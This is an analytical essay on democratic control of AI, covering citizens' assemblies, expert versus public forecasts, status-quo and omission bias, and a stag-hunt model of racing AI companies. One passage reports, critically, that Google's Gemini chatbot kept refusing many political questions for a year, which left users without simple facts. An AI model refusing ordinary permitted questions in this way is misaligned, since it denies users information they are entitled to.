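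Deliberation by a small group can be combined with a public vote. In Oregon, a small panel of citizens studies a ballot question and writes a summary of the arguments for and against, which the state sends to voters. A referendum on AI could use the same method, giving voters at least one source not written by a chatbot or a campaign.

### One release decision, taken apart

Suppose a company has built a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and someone has to decide whether the public may use it. The decision depends partly on facts, such as how often the model finds a flaw that an ordinary attacker would have missed, how quickly hospitals and banks would repair the flaws it found for them, and whether a rival would release something similar within three months anyway. Security researchers can answer these factual questions much better than 100 people chosen by lot, and voting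 on them would add little.

Suppose the researchers estimate that releasing the model would save businesses $5 billion a year, but with a 1 percent chance each year of an attack on hospitals that kills 300 people. That is three expected deaths a year. No one can determine from knowledge of software whether the savings justify those deaths, whether one disaster that kills 300 people is worse than 300 accidents that kill one person each, or whether it matters that businesses get the savings while patients bear the risk.

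An economist might reply that governments answer such questions all the time. American agencies commonly value a "statistical life" at a little over $10 million, so three expected deaths would be valued at perhaps $40 million, and the benefits are over a hundred times larger. This calculation is useful, but choosing to use it is a moral decision, because it treats a patient's death as something that a business's savings can outweigh. Many people would accept this for road building, since nearly everyone uses the roads, but they might not accept it when a company exposes people to a risk to benefit its customers.

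Facts and values are also harder to separate than this suggests. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements whenever they decide the evidence is good enough, because how much evidence they need depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the researchers think the yearly risk could be anything from 0.1 to 10 percent, they take a position on how cautious to be when they report "1 percent".

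A sensible division of labour would have researchers publish the full range of risk estimates, along with their disagreements. A legislature or assembly would then decide how much risk is acceptable, preferably before anyone knows which company's model the decision will affect. Members would need to understand the estimates but not produce them.

Similar disagreements about values appear in policy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found that experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining workers. The public supported those too, but also wanted broader ones, including a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Some of this difference could come from mistaken beliefs about what a basic income would do, which experts could correct. The rest is about what society owes people who lose their jobs, and experts have no special authority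 on that.

### Who predicts AI better?

Most people know fairly little about AI, though it depends on the test. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center asked about 11,000 American adults to recognise AI in six everyday uses, such as customer service chatbots. Only 30 percent got all six right. ChatGPT was a few weeks old, so people may do better now. But recognising AI is much easier than judging what it will be able to do next year.

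Forecasts offer a harder test, because people have to answer before anyone knows the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters by their record, such as finishing in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament.

One question in the spring 2026 survey used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the longest software task a model can complete with an 80 percent success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The table gives some results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

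| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year AI manages eight-hour tasks (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that managed tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of December, more than seven months away. The experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts were less than half an hour above the model's result.

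The public did only slightly worse than the experts on this question, but the gap is much wider for eight-hour tasks. Getting from three hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings, so even if the record doubled only once a year, models would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Progress could slow, but the public's forecast of 2037 looks very late, and the experts' forecast of 2030 looks rather late too.

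Experts have underestimated AI progress before. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming benchmark would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader commented on that post that the benchmark had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five.

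A 2022 tournament offers a larger comparison, with 169 experts and superforecasters. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts gave an average probability of 24.6 percent to the results AI systems later achieved on four benchmarks, while superforecasters gave 9.7 percent. One of these results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which experts had put at 8.6 percent and superforecasters at 2.3 percent.

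Experts and other forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey forecasts with actual results. The median forecast for a very difficult mathematics benchmark was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. But the same respondents underestimated scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 points, and that kind of error matters for decisions about whether to release a model.

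The 2022 tournament gives Brennan some support. Across 38 questions on subjects from AI to bioweapons, a sample of educated members of the public did far worse than the participants. They were about as accurate as you would expect the participant ranked third from the bottom in a hundred to be. There is also some support for Condorcet, because the median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. This suggests that combining judgements helps, at least among people who know something about the subject.

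The institute found no relation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about catastrophe as much as everyone else. There is therefore no proven group of experts to defer to on how dangerous AI is, which is the question that matters most in some release decisions.

The public's relative pessimism about AI's effects, in the last row of the table, is not clearly a mistake either. The twenty years covered by the question have not passed, and "positive" depends on what people value. An expert who expects new medicines and a cashier who expects to lose her job could agree on every fact and still answer differently.

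### What changes when people deliberate

The people in these surveys mostly answered alone. Supporters of assemblies think people judge better after hearing evidence and listening to each other. In September 2019 James Fishkin, Larry Diamond and colleagues tested this with "America in One Room", a deliberative poll of 523 registered voters. A survey firm recruited a national sample, and the organisers brought the participants to Texas, where they spent a long weekend talking in small groups and questioning experts. A control group of 844 people answered the same questionnaires without attending.

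Some opinions changed a great deal. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to come legally fell from 79 to 40 percent. Democratic support for giving every child a savings bond at birth fell from 62 to 21 percent. Republicans and Democrats also came to like each other more. About a year later, the participants' voting still differed from the control group's.

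These are very large effects for one weekend, but they show that people changed their minds, not that their new opinions were better. The participants had also agreed to spend a weekend discussing politics, which many people would refuse to do. Ovadya notes that deliberative polls let people choose only from a list of options, while a citizens' assembly usually writes its own report. Whoever wrote the list in Texas therefore had some influence over the result, as the writer of any survey does. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that even the "slow progress" scenario in the Forecasting Research Institute's questions assumed household robots that an optimistic Morgan Stanley analyst did not expect until about 2035.

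For a 2018 paper, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues measured accuracy directly by asking 5,180 people in Buenos Aires general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then discussed some questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual ones. The students in the Zurich experiment only saw numbers, whereas people in Buenos Aires could give their reasons, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Discussion may make people less independent and still improve their answers if they learn something from it.

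Facts about the Eiffel Tower are much easier to settle than the ethics of a release, though. For divisive questions, the best-known recent experiment is by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who published it in *Science* in 2024. They built an AI mediator called the "Habermas Machine", after the philosopher, and tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five. The procedure went like this:

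- Each member wrote down an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
- A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them.
- The system presented the statement with the best predicted support, and members criticised it.
- The system revised the statement in light of the criticisms, and members rated the result.

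In experiments by Tessler and colleagues, participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points with mediation, but it did not rise when people only read each other's opinions. The revised statements also gave considerable weight to the minority's criticisms. An online assembly of 200 people who resembled the British population produced similar results.

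A preference of 56 percent is a modest lead, and the human mediators were other participants rather than professionals. The participants exchanged text with a machine and never talked to each other, so they missed whatever people gain from meeting someone they disagree with. The machine did not check facts, so a group that believed something false about AI could have converged on a well-written statement of it.

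Experts can influence a citizens' assembly. In France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, 150 people chosen by lot produced 149 proposals over seven sessions. Ter-Minassian takes this as evidence that ordinary people can handle complicated subjects, but she also reports that some members felt the experts were steering them, especially when the advice conflicted with what the members wanted. An assembly on AI would face the same problem and would have fewer independent experts to choose from.

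### Democracy as more than adding up opinions

In *AI and Democratic Publics* (2025), the political scientists Farrell and Han argue that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on deliberation and lotteries, which treat democracy as a way of getting a good judgement from individuals who have set aside their interests. They think people mostly form their political views in groups and take part because they have interests to defend.

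Their deeper argument is that democracy lasts because the losers of an election accept the result, expecting to be able to bargain now and perhaps win later. Parties, unions and campaign groups make this possible because they last long enough to make deals and keep them. An assembly that meets for a few weekends and dissolves cannot do that. It might find a better policy than the parties would, but nobody would be left to defend that policy when it came under attack.

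*Voices in the Code* (2022), by David Robinson, describes how the United States developed a new algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. The weight it gave to factors such as age would help determine who lived. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but they came to share it with patients and donor families, who understood the problem differently. Reaching a compromise took a decade. Not everyone liked the algorithm, but most of those involved could accept it.

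Nobody in this dispute was neutral, and Farrell and Han think that was an advantage. People kept coming back because they cared about the outcome, and they got to know each other's arguments well enough to reach a deal. Their other main example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that included mosques, churches, rural groups and childcare centres. It stayed together in 2022 even though its members disagreed sharply about abortion, partly because their leaders had spent years meeting and negotiating. The following year it helped pass a large package of social legislation in a state senate with a one-vote majority.

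Farrell and Han admit that they exaggerate the contrast with deliberation for the sake of clarity. They see a useful supporting role for citizens' juries. They call the Habermas Machine "something genuinely new in the world" and wonder whether it could help groups with opposed interests find common ground. They also concede that organised groups can damage democracy, as some did in Weimar Germany.

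Relying on organised groups to govern AI leaves out people who can't tell in advance that they will be harmed. Translators, actors, their employers and kidney patients know that AI affects them, so they can organise and bargain over its use. The future victims of a cyberattack or an engineered virus don't know who they are yet, so they can't organise or send representatives to the negotiations. A group chosen by lot at least includes people who might become victims.

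## Do democratic processes overcome inaction or cause delay?

A common complaint about democratic processes is that they are slow, and even a wise decision is useless if it comes too late. Ovadya and colleagues, however, think these processes can help organisations overcome a "bias for inaction", the tendency to leave a contested matter undecided because every choice angers someone.

Together, AI companies release new models every few weeks, but they can be slow to settle questions on which their staff, customers and critics disagree. In 2024, for example, Google stopped its chatbot Gemini from answering questions about elections, and a year later Gemini was still refusing many questions about politics. This let Google avoid deciding what a fair answer would look like, but it also left users without some simple facts.

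### How a question gets stuck

Ovadya and colleagues state the claim briefly, but the checklist they offer decision-makers suggests how it would work. It asks whether powerful groups disagree, whether the staff disagree too, and whether a fair process might soften the criticism. Spelled out, the mechanism has five steps:

1. A question comes up on which people inside and outside the organisation disagree.
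2. Several of them can block an answer, either formally or by making it too costly.
3. Whoever pushes an answer through takes the blame if it goes badly, while people rarely blame anyone for leaving the question open.
4. The question therefore stays open, even if nearly everyone would prefer some answer to none.
5. An outside process that the parties consider fair supplies an answer and takes some of the blame for it.

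In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students a series of choices, such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students saw a plain list of options, while others read that one of the options was already in place. Extrapolating from the answers, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that if two options were equally popular on a plain list, 59 percent of people would choose the one already in place. With four equally popular options, 38.5 percent would choose it, rather than 25 percent. A company with many possible rules for its chatbot might therefore find its current practice especially hard to leave. The bias toward the existing option was weaker when people had strong preferences. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a replication with about 600 Americans, found strong support for the bias in three of four scenarios.

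Keeping things as they are usually means doing nothing, so these results do not show which of the two people prefer. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated them by using cases where things would change unless someone acted. They asked 50 students to choose between options such as two loan plans, and varied which plan was in force and which would result from doing nothing. When only the need to act varied, 72 percent of the switches in students' answers favoured doing nothing, but the switches split almost evenly between keeping and changing the existing plan when only that plan varied.

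The distinction matters for AI because doing nothing rarely keeps things as they are. If a company never writes a rule on political persuasion, its chatbot still gets more persuasive with each new model. People who prefer inaction may let that happen even if they would have voted against it.

The preference for inaction, called omission bias, seems to come partly from how people assign blame. In an experiment in *Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990), 53 students considered a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but kills some children. Any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000 would save lives overall. Yet 23 percent of the students thought the government should tolerate no deaths from a compulsory vaccine, and only 9 percent would tolerate nine or more. Some objected that vaccination would cause deaths, but seemed not to hold anyone responsible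 for the deaths that would result from withholding it.

In a second experiment, Ritov and Baron studied how people act when they feel they are missing information. As predicted, students hesitated more when some children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine and no available test could identify them, even though the overall risk was the same. Companies often say that a question needs more research, and they are often right, but sometimes nobody can get the missing information before acting.

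These studies only modestly support the mechanism. Ritov and Baron report that most of their participants showed no bias, and that people who are responsible for others can lean towards acting, which may well be true of executives. *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* argues that the vaccination research has not convincingly shown that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate, or that such reluctance would be a bias.

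An organisation can get stuck even without bias. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) defines a "veto player" as anyone who must agree before a change can be made. Changing a law in Greece requires only the parliament's agreement, while in the United States the House, the Senate and the president must normally all agree. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their views, the fewer changes they can all accept.

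### A company divided over political persuasion

Suppose a company has to decide how much its chatbot may help people influence how others vote. On a scale from 0 (it refuses anything political) to 10 (it does whatever the law allows), the safety team wants 2, the lawyers want 4 and the sales team wants 8. All three have to approve any rule. There is no rule yet, and in practice the chatbot is at 5. The safety team and the lawyers would both prefer 4 to 5, but the sales team would veto that. The sales team would prefer 6, but the other two would veto it.

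Then the company releases a better model that can tailor messages to individual voters. Without a rule, the chatbot is now at 9, which is more than even the sales team wants. The three teams can now agree, but only on something between 7 and 9, because the sales team would rather keep 9 than accept anything below 7. Because they didn't act earlier, the company has ended up far from what two of the three teams wanted.

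A citizens' assembly might have helped while the chatbot was still at 5. Ovadya and colleagues outline one that would advise the British government on the risks of AI persuasion. Its 100 members, chosen by lot, would meet for 60 hours over six full days and four evenings. Suppose the company held a similar assembly, and it recommended that the chatbot help anyone write a political speech but never tailor messages to individual voters. Suppose also that this policy is a 4 on the scale.

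The sales team could still veto the assembly's recommendation. The assembly would end the deadlock only if the company had agreed in advance to accept its recommendation, or if publicly rejecting it would hurt the sales team more than the rule would.

The company could also give the assembly its own veto. Tsebelis shows that a new veto player makes no difference if its view lies between those of the existing ones. An assembly at 4 is between the safety team and the sales team, so it would not block anything both teams accepted. An assembly at 10, however, would be an obstacle, because it would veto even the move from 9 to 8.

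The last step of the mechanism, in which an outside process takes some of the blame, also has some experimental support. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher let people choose a fair or an unfair division of money or delegate the choice to someone else, and then let others punish them. Delegating shifted the blame, and this was a strong motive for delegating.

That result is slightly embarrassing for supporters of assemblies, because shifting blame can let someone escape responsibility. *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones, so they keep awkward subjects off the agenda or "pass the buck". A company could avoid blame similarly by holding an assembly, keeping the right to ignore it, and pointing to it whenever anyone complained.

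An undemocratic outside body can also end a deadlock. From 1977 to 1988, the US government closed almost no major military bases because each had defenders in Congress. Congress then let an independent commission draw up a list of closures that would take effect as a whole unless Congress rejected it. In five rounds, this procedure closed more than 350 installations without a public vote. A divided AI company could similarly hire an arbitrator, who would be cheaper than an assembly. But users and political parties would have less reason to accept an arbitrator's rule on persuasion, because the company would have chosen the one person who made it.

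### Abortion in Ireland and climate policy in France

Ireland's parliament avoided legislating on abortion for decades. Voters put a near-total ban in the constitution in 1983. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that abortion was nevertheless lawful when a woman's life was at real risk, but parliament took until 2013 to pass a law setting out how doctors should apply the ruling.

In 2016 Ireland's parliament created a citizens' assembly of 99 residents with a judge as its chair. The members spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017, and 64 percent then voted that abortion should be available for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. This was much more liberal than many politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee studied the report and largely agreed. In May 2018, 66 percent of voters chose to remove the ban on abortion.

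The French convention on climate also followed a deadlock. In late 2018 the "yellow vest" protests forced the government to abandon a planned rise in fuel tax. President Emmanuel Macron then asked 150 people chosen by lot how France could, in a spirit of social justice, cut its emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. He promised to send their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulations.

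When the members presented their 149 proposals in June 2020, Macron rejected three, including a speed limit of 110 kilometres an hour on motorways. Ministers and legislators weakened many others. For example, the convention had proposed ending domestic flights where the train took less than four hours, but the law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. By then the members had already given the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how it treated their proposals.

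The Irish assembly's mandate on abortion covered one article of the constitution, whereas the French convention's covered transport, housing, food, work and consumption. Airlines, farmers and carmakers each had a few of the French proposals to fight, and they could fight them one at a time in different ministries.

Ireland had also decided in advance how to handle the assembly's recommendations. The resolution that created the assembly required its report on abortion to go to a parliamentary committee, and committed the government to respond to every recommendation and give a date for any referendum it accepted. Macron promised more, but his promise was personal, and he did not say what would happen when a minister or legislator disagreed with a proposal.

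The Irish process also ended with a binding vote, because only a referendum can change Ireland's constitution. Politicians could support holding one without having to defend every detail of the assembly's report, and the result was very hard for opponents to dismiss. Macron planned a referendum on adding climate protection to the French constitution, but both chambers of parliament first had to agree on the same text. Choosing citizens by lottery and having them deliberate did not remove that requirement. The Senate refused to say that France "guarantees" the protection of the environment, and the government gave up in July 2021.

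Ireland fits the mechanism well, but the assembly may deserve only part of the credit. Opinion had been moving against the ban for years, and exit polls suggested that most voters had made up their minds long before the campaign. A binding vote can also leave the law unchanged. In March 2024, after another Irish assembly recommended changes to the constitution's provisions on families and care, voters rejected both amendments the government had drafted, by about two to one and three to one.

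The French members also showed the bias for inaction when they left the fuel tax, the subject of the protests, out of their proposals. People chosen by lot can prefer to avoid the question that divides them most, even if they don't face re-election.

### When procedure becomes an obstacle

The opposite view is that democratic procedure mostly gives people more chances to say no. Tsebelis offers an example from the European Union. National governments used to need unanimity in the Council of Ministers, so any of them could block a decision by withholding consent. They acted faster after they introduced decisions by qualified majority in 1987, passing hundreds of laws and completing the single market within five years.

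Public participation can act as a veto if most of the people who take part are opponents. Katherine Levine Einstein and colleagues read the minutes of planning meetings in 97 towns around Boston, where anyone could comment on proposed housing. Only about 15 percent of the comments supported the projects. People who might have moved into the new homes did not know it yet and did not attend. A public hearing on every AI release could draw a similarly lopsided crowd, though it might be made up of company lobbyists rather than opponents. Choosing participants by lottery largely avoids this problem.

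The US Senate's attempt to regulate AI is often cited as a warning about slow legislatures. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organised nine "AI Insight Forums", where senators met technology executives and other guests in private. The 2024 report that followed mostly emphasised new funding. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) lists the kinds of bills that then stalled: protection of elections from deceptive AI, disclosure in political advertising, safeguards for high-risk systems, and privacy. All had some support from both parties.

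Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg, who had objected to the closed meetings from the start, think the secrecy contributed, because neither the press nor the public learned enough about the proposals to see a need for action. This is plausible but hard to establish, because most bills in Congress fail. Democrats also controlled the Senate at the time while Republicans controlled the House, so Tsebelis's theory would have predicted little change whether the meetings were open or closed.

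Either way, the forums are poor evidence that public participation causes delay, because the public could not participate. They show that leaving people out does not guarantee speed. Voters have since acted faster than Congress on data centres, one subject where they had the chance. According to Hickok and Rotenberg, voters favoured restricting them in 46 of 47 local ballot measures at the 2026 midterm elections. Those decisions were clear, but they were to stop or limit something, and people who complain about delay usually have other kinds of decisions in mind.

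### How slow is too slow?

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei how Anthropic should set the principles in Claude's constitution. Patel pointed out that a country's constitution has a formal amendment process, whereas Anthropic's staff can rewrite Claude's at any time. Amodei described three "loops" for improving the document. Anthropic revises it when the model behaves badly, companies publish their constitutions so that critics can compare them, and society at large contributes its views.

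For the third loop, Amodei imagined a law requiring every AI model's constitution to begin with the same section, which would override anything a company added. He quickly ruled this out for now because legislatures are slow, in the remark Lovely later quoted against him. He also thought such a law would be too rigid, though he left open the possibility of a lighter version.

The differences in speed are real, as some examples show.

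| Process | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Release of Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, late 2025 | 23 days from first to last |
| Irish assembly's work on abortion | 5 months, and another 13 to the referendum |
| French climate convention | Almost 9 months, and another 14 to the law |
| European Union's AI Act | 39 months from proposal to entry into force |

A democratic process is too slow only if the question changes before the process ends, and questions about values usually change more slowly than AI models do. An assembly that started in late July 2025 and took five months would have begun before OpenAI released GPT-5 and ended after it released GPT-5.2. If the assembly's task had been to decide whether GPT-5 was safe enough to release, its decision would have come too late to be useful. But a rule against tailoring political messages to individual voters would have applied equally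 well to both models.

This weakens Amodei's objection to a special section set by law. The section would presumably contain a few principles that should not change every month, such as that a model must never help anyone rig an election. Companies could keep revising everything below it. The objection is much stronger against laws that specify particular tests or technical measures, because these can be out of date before they take effect.

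Legislatures can also act quickly. In March 2020 the British government introduced an emergency bill on the coronavirus, and it became law six days later. It passed quickly because nearly everyone who could have blocked it agreed to it, though members of parliament had very little time to examine it.

Amodei acknowledges that speed can be dangerous inside a company too. He told Patel that he worries about someone coming into his office with half a page of notes and saying, "Dario, you have two minutes", about a choice that later turns out to matter more than any other. A company that can decide that quickly has no bias for inaction, but few people would want it to choose a rule on election persuasion in two minutes.

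Lovely notes in Obsolete that Amodei told CBS joint oversight by democratic governments "would be the work of years", but has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. If both are true, the systems could arrive before the oversight does. Amodei treats the slowness of legislatures as a reason to be careful about regulation, but it could equally be a reason to start the oversight now or to develop the systems more slowly.

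### Making democratic decisions faster

Ovadya and colleagues concede that democratic systems can be very slow, but do not think this is inevitable. They add that a company can hold a public process sooner than a government can pass a law, so democratic legitimacy need not wait for a country's slowest institution. A company's process can happen sooner, but it lacks the authority of a law and does not remove the company's fear of falling behind its rivals.

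Much of an assembly's duration is time between meetings. The 60 hours in the British example are about a week and a half of full-time work. Members could finish within two weeks if they met on consecutive days, as jurors do, and organisers paid for their lost wages and childcare. But they would have less time to think between sessions, and experts would have less time to answer questions that came up.

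AI can save some of the remaining time by translating, summarising and drafting. The Habermas Machine can turn a group's written opinions into a statement most of them accept, which human facilitators might need days to do. But Ovadya and colleagues note that it does not inform participants, that its statements are not policies that could be carried out directly, and that people could skew the result by misrepresenting their views. An assembly on persuasion would therefore still need days to hear evidence, and somebody would still have to turn its statement into a rule. Using a model to help draft rules for its own maker also creates a conflict of interest.

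With a standing assembly, nobody has to persuade politicians to create a new body for every question. Since 2019 the German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent council of 24 citizens, chosen by lot, who serve for 18 months. They choose subjects for temporary assemblies and check what parliament does with the recommendations. Ovadya suggests a related approach, "democracy-as-a-service", in which outside organisations would have staff and methods ready for whoever needs a process. A standing body on AI would also let members apply what they learn to several questions. But lobbyists would know whom to approach, and members who served for years might start to resemble the politicians they were supposed to complement. Short, overlapping terms would reduce both problems.

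Pre-agreed triggers address another cause of delay, deciding whether to ask the public at all. A company could commit to convening an assembly whenever a new model changes more votes in tests than human campaigners do. It would give up some power, since it could no longer choose when to ask. The commitment could also set interim rules, such as barring the model from tailoring political messages until the assembly has reported.

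Such a default reverses the effect of inaction, because the restriction stays in place if nobody acts. It also gives people who like the restriction a reason to delay the process. Tsebelis notes that people tend to praise stability when they like the existing policy and complain of paralysis when they don't, so supporters and critics of AI would probably disagree about which default is neutral. A time limit would help. Ovadya and colleagues mention decisions that bind a company for only two years, which would force someone to review the rule after several generations of models.

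Triggers work badly for surprises, because nobody can write a condition for a danger they haven't thought of. Ovadya and colleagues see emergencies as a reason to give less power to a democratic process. If a model is helping criminals attack hospitals, the company should switch off the dangerous function immediately, and the public can review the decision afterwards.

When urgent decisions recur, the most promising way to avoid delay is for the legislature to delegate them to a regulator. In November 2020 Pfizer asked the US Food and Drug Administration for emergency authorisation of its coronavirus vaccine, and the agency granted it three weeks later. Congress had created the procedure in 2004, so it did not have to vote on the vaccine. Elected representatives could similarly set a safety threshold for AI, and a regulator could apply it roughly as fast as companies release models. The regulator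 would need enough staff who understood the models.

A regulator whose approval is required is a new veto player, though, and omission bias inclines it to refuse. People will know to blame the regulator if it approves a model that someone then uses in an attack, but if it holds back a model that would have found the flaw the attackers used, the victims will probably never find out. A legislature could make the two mistakes more equally visible by requiring the regulator to publish the losses it expects from each delay alongside the risks it expects from each release.

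## Can democratic bodies help rival companies and states to coordinate?

A national regulator can make every company in its country wait for the same tests, so that no company loses ground to a domestic rival by being careful, but it has no such power over companies abroad. Supporters of democratic decisions about AI think public bodies could help rivals coordinate both within a country and across borders, because competitors who distrust each other might still believe a body that none of them controls.

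### How Britain settled embryo research

In 1978 an Englishwoman, Lesley Brown, gave birth to the first baby conceived outside the body. Doctors who treated infertility this way often had embryos left over, and scientists wanted to study them. Some people hoped the research would lead to treatments for infertility and inherited diseases, while others thought it amounted to killing human beings.

In 1982 the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry. Her committee of 16 took evidence from doctors, scientists, religious groups and members of the public, and reported in 1984. It recommended that Parliament allow research on human embryos under licence, but only for the first 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point a line of cells appears that marks where the body will form. The committee thought people needed a definite limit to ease their anxiety, and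 days are easy to count. It did not claim to have proved that an embryo's moral status changes at 14 days. Three members opposed any embryo research.

The dispute continued after the report. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban the research, and its opponents had to delay it until it ran out of time. In April 1990 the parties let their MPs vote as they liked, and they supported research by 364 to 193. The law they passed that year created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, to license and inspect clinics and laboratories. Doctors and embryo researchers must be a minority of its members, and none of them can chair it. Anyone who keeps an embryo past the limit can go to prison for up to ten years.

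This gave each side some reason to be confident that the other would keep to the agreement. Opponents had feared that two weeks would soon become four, but inspectors could now check compliance and only Parliament could change the limit. Scientists who had feared that the next scandal would bring a ban could point to a licence. The inquiry was not itself democratic, because ministers chose its members, and its limit became binding on everyone only when elected MPs voted for it.

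In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave residents a more direct part in a similar dispute. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes how the city asked a board of residents, including a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor, whether Harvard should be allowed to build a gene-splicing laboratory. After months of hearings, the board allowed the work, with safeguards close to those scientists had already recommended. Observer credits these clear rules with drawing the biotechnology industry to Cambridge. They may well have helped, though the companies also had good reasons to settle near Harvard and MIT.

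A similar body for AI might start with some goodwill. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or the industry to address guardrails for AI. But the British solution would be hard to copy. Until 2016 scientists could rarely keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for much more than a week, so for its first 25 years the 14-day limit restricted almost none of their work. A limit on frontier AI would cost companies money from the day it took effect. It would also lack an obvious threshold, since nobody knows exactly what amount of computing or what test score makes a model dangerous. And a British laboratory lost little if a foreign one kept embryos for longer, whereas a foreign AI company that ignores British limits may take customers from British companies and build something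 that harms people in Britain.

Within one country, a public body can also reward companies for keeping to a standard. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans serving two-year terms. After three months of training, the members would select three constitutions for AI models. Companies could ignore these choices, but they would then lose access to federal contracts that required one of the three. This would give rivals a common standard. The incentive would not work on a Chinese company that had no prospect of winning an American contract.

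### Two races and a stag

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) discuss rivals with no government in common. Audrey Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first minister of digital affairs. The paper describes two linked races, one between American companies and one between the United States and China. The main argument against binding rules for American companies is that China would win if they slowed down. The race between the states therefore gives the companies an excuse, which they would lose if the two states stopped racing.

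People often describe such races as prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think they are closer to a "stag hunt", a game named after a parable of Jean-Jacques Rousseau's. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a small but certain meal. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, so he leaves only if he expects someone else to. In AI, the stag is development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare is the temporary lead a company or country can gain by racing.

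If the stag hunt is the right model, rivals can coordinate without a world government forcing them to. Landemore and Tang think they need assurance, which requires verification and a witness they all believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, which is a start on verification. But each company engages its own evaluators and sets the thresholds they judge it against, so a rival company has little reason to be reassured, and a rival government has even less. As the witness, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

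### The hunt in numbers

Suppose five companies each decide whether to pace (develop AI slowly enough to make it safe) or to race. If all five pace, each gets a payoff of 4. A company that races gets 3 whatever the others do, and a company that paces while any other races gets 0.

| | All four rivals pace | At least one rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Your company paces | 4 | 0 |
| Your company races | 3 | 3 |

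If *p* is the probability that all four rivals pace, pacing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3, so pacing is better only if *p* is above 75 percent. If each rival is 90 percent likely to pace, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or 66 percent, and racing is better. At 95 percent each, the chance is 81 percent and pacing is better. The threshold is about 93 percent per rival, and with ten rivals it would be about 97 percent. Companies can therefore end up racing even if they all want the same outcome and are all fairly reliable.

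A shared regulator makes coordination much easier. If one agency supervises all five companies and has a 90 percent chance of making them pace, each company faces about a 90 percent chance that all four of its rivals will pace. If each rival instead had an independent 90 percent chance of pacing, the chance that all four would do so would be about 66 percent.

Verification makes cheating less likely and reduces the harm to those who trusted a cheat. Suppose evaluators would discover a cheat early enough for the other companies to start racing again and still get 2 instead of 0. Pacing is then worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is more than 3 whenever *p* is above 50 percent. Rivals who are 90 percent reliable are now reliable enough to make pacing worthwhile.

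All of this depends on no company preferring to race when all the others pace. Suppose instead that a company that races while its rivals all pace takes the whole market and gets 5, compared with 4 if it paces too. If any rival races, it gets 3 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is now better in both cases, so all five companies race and get 3 each, though they would all prefer to pace together and get 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance does not solve it, because a company that is certain its rivals will pace still gains by racing.

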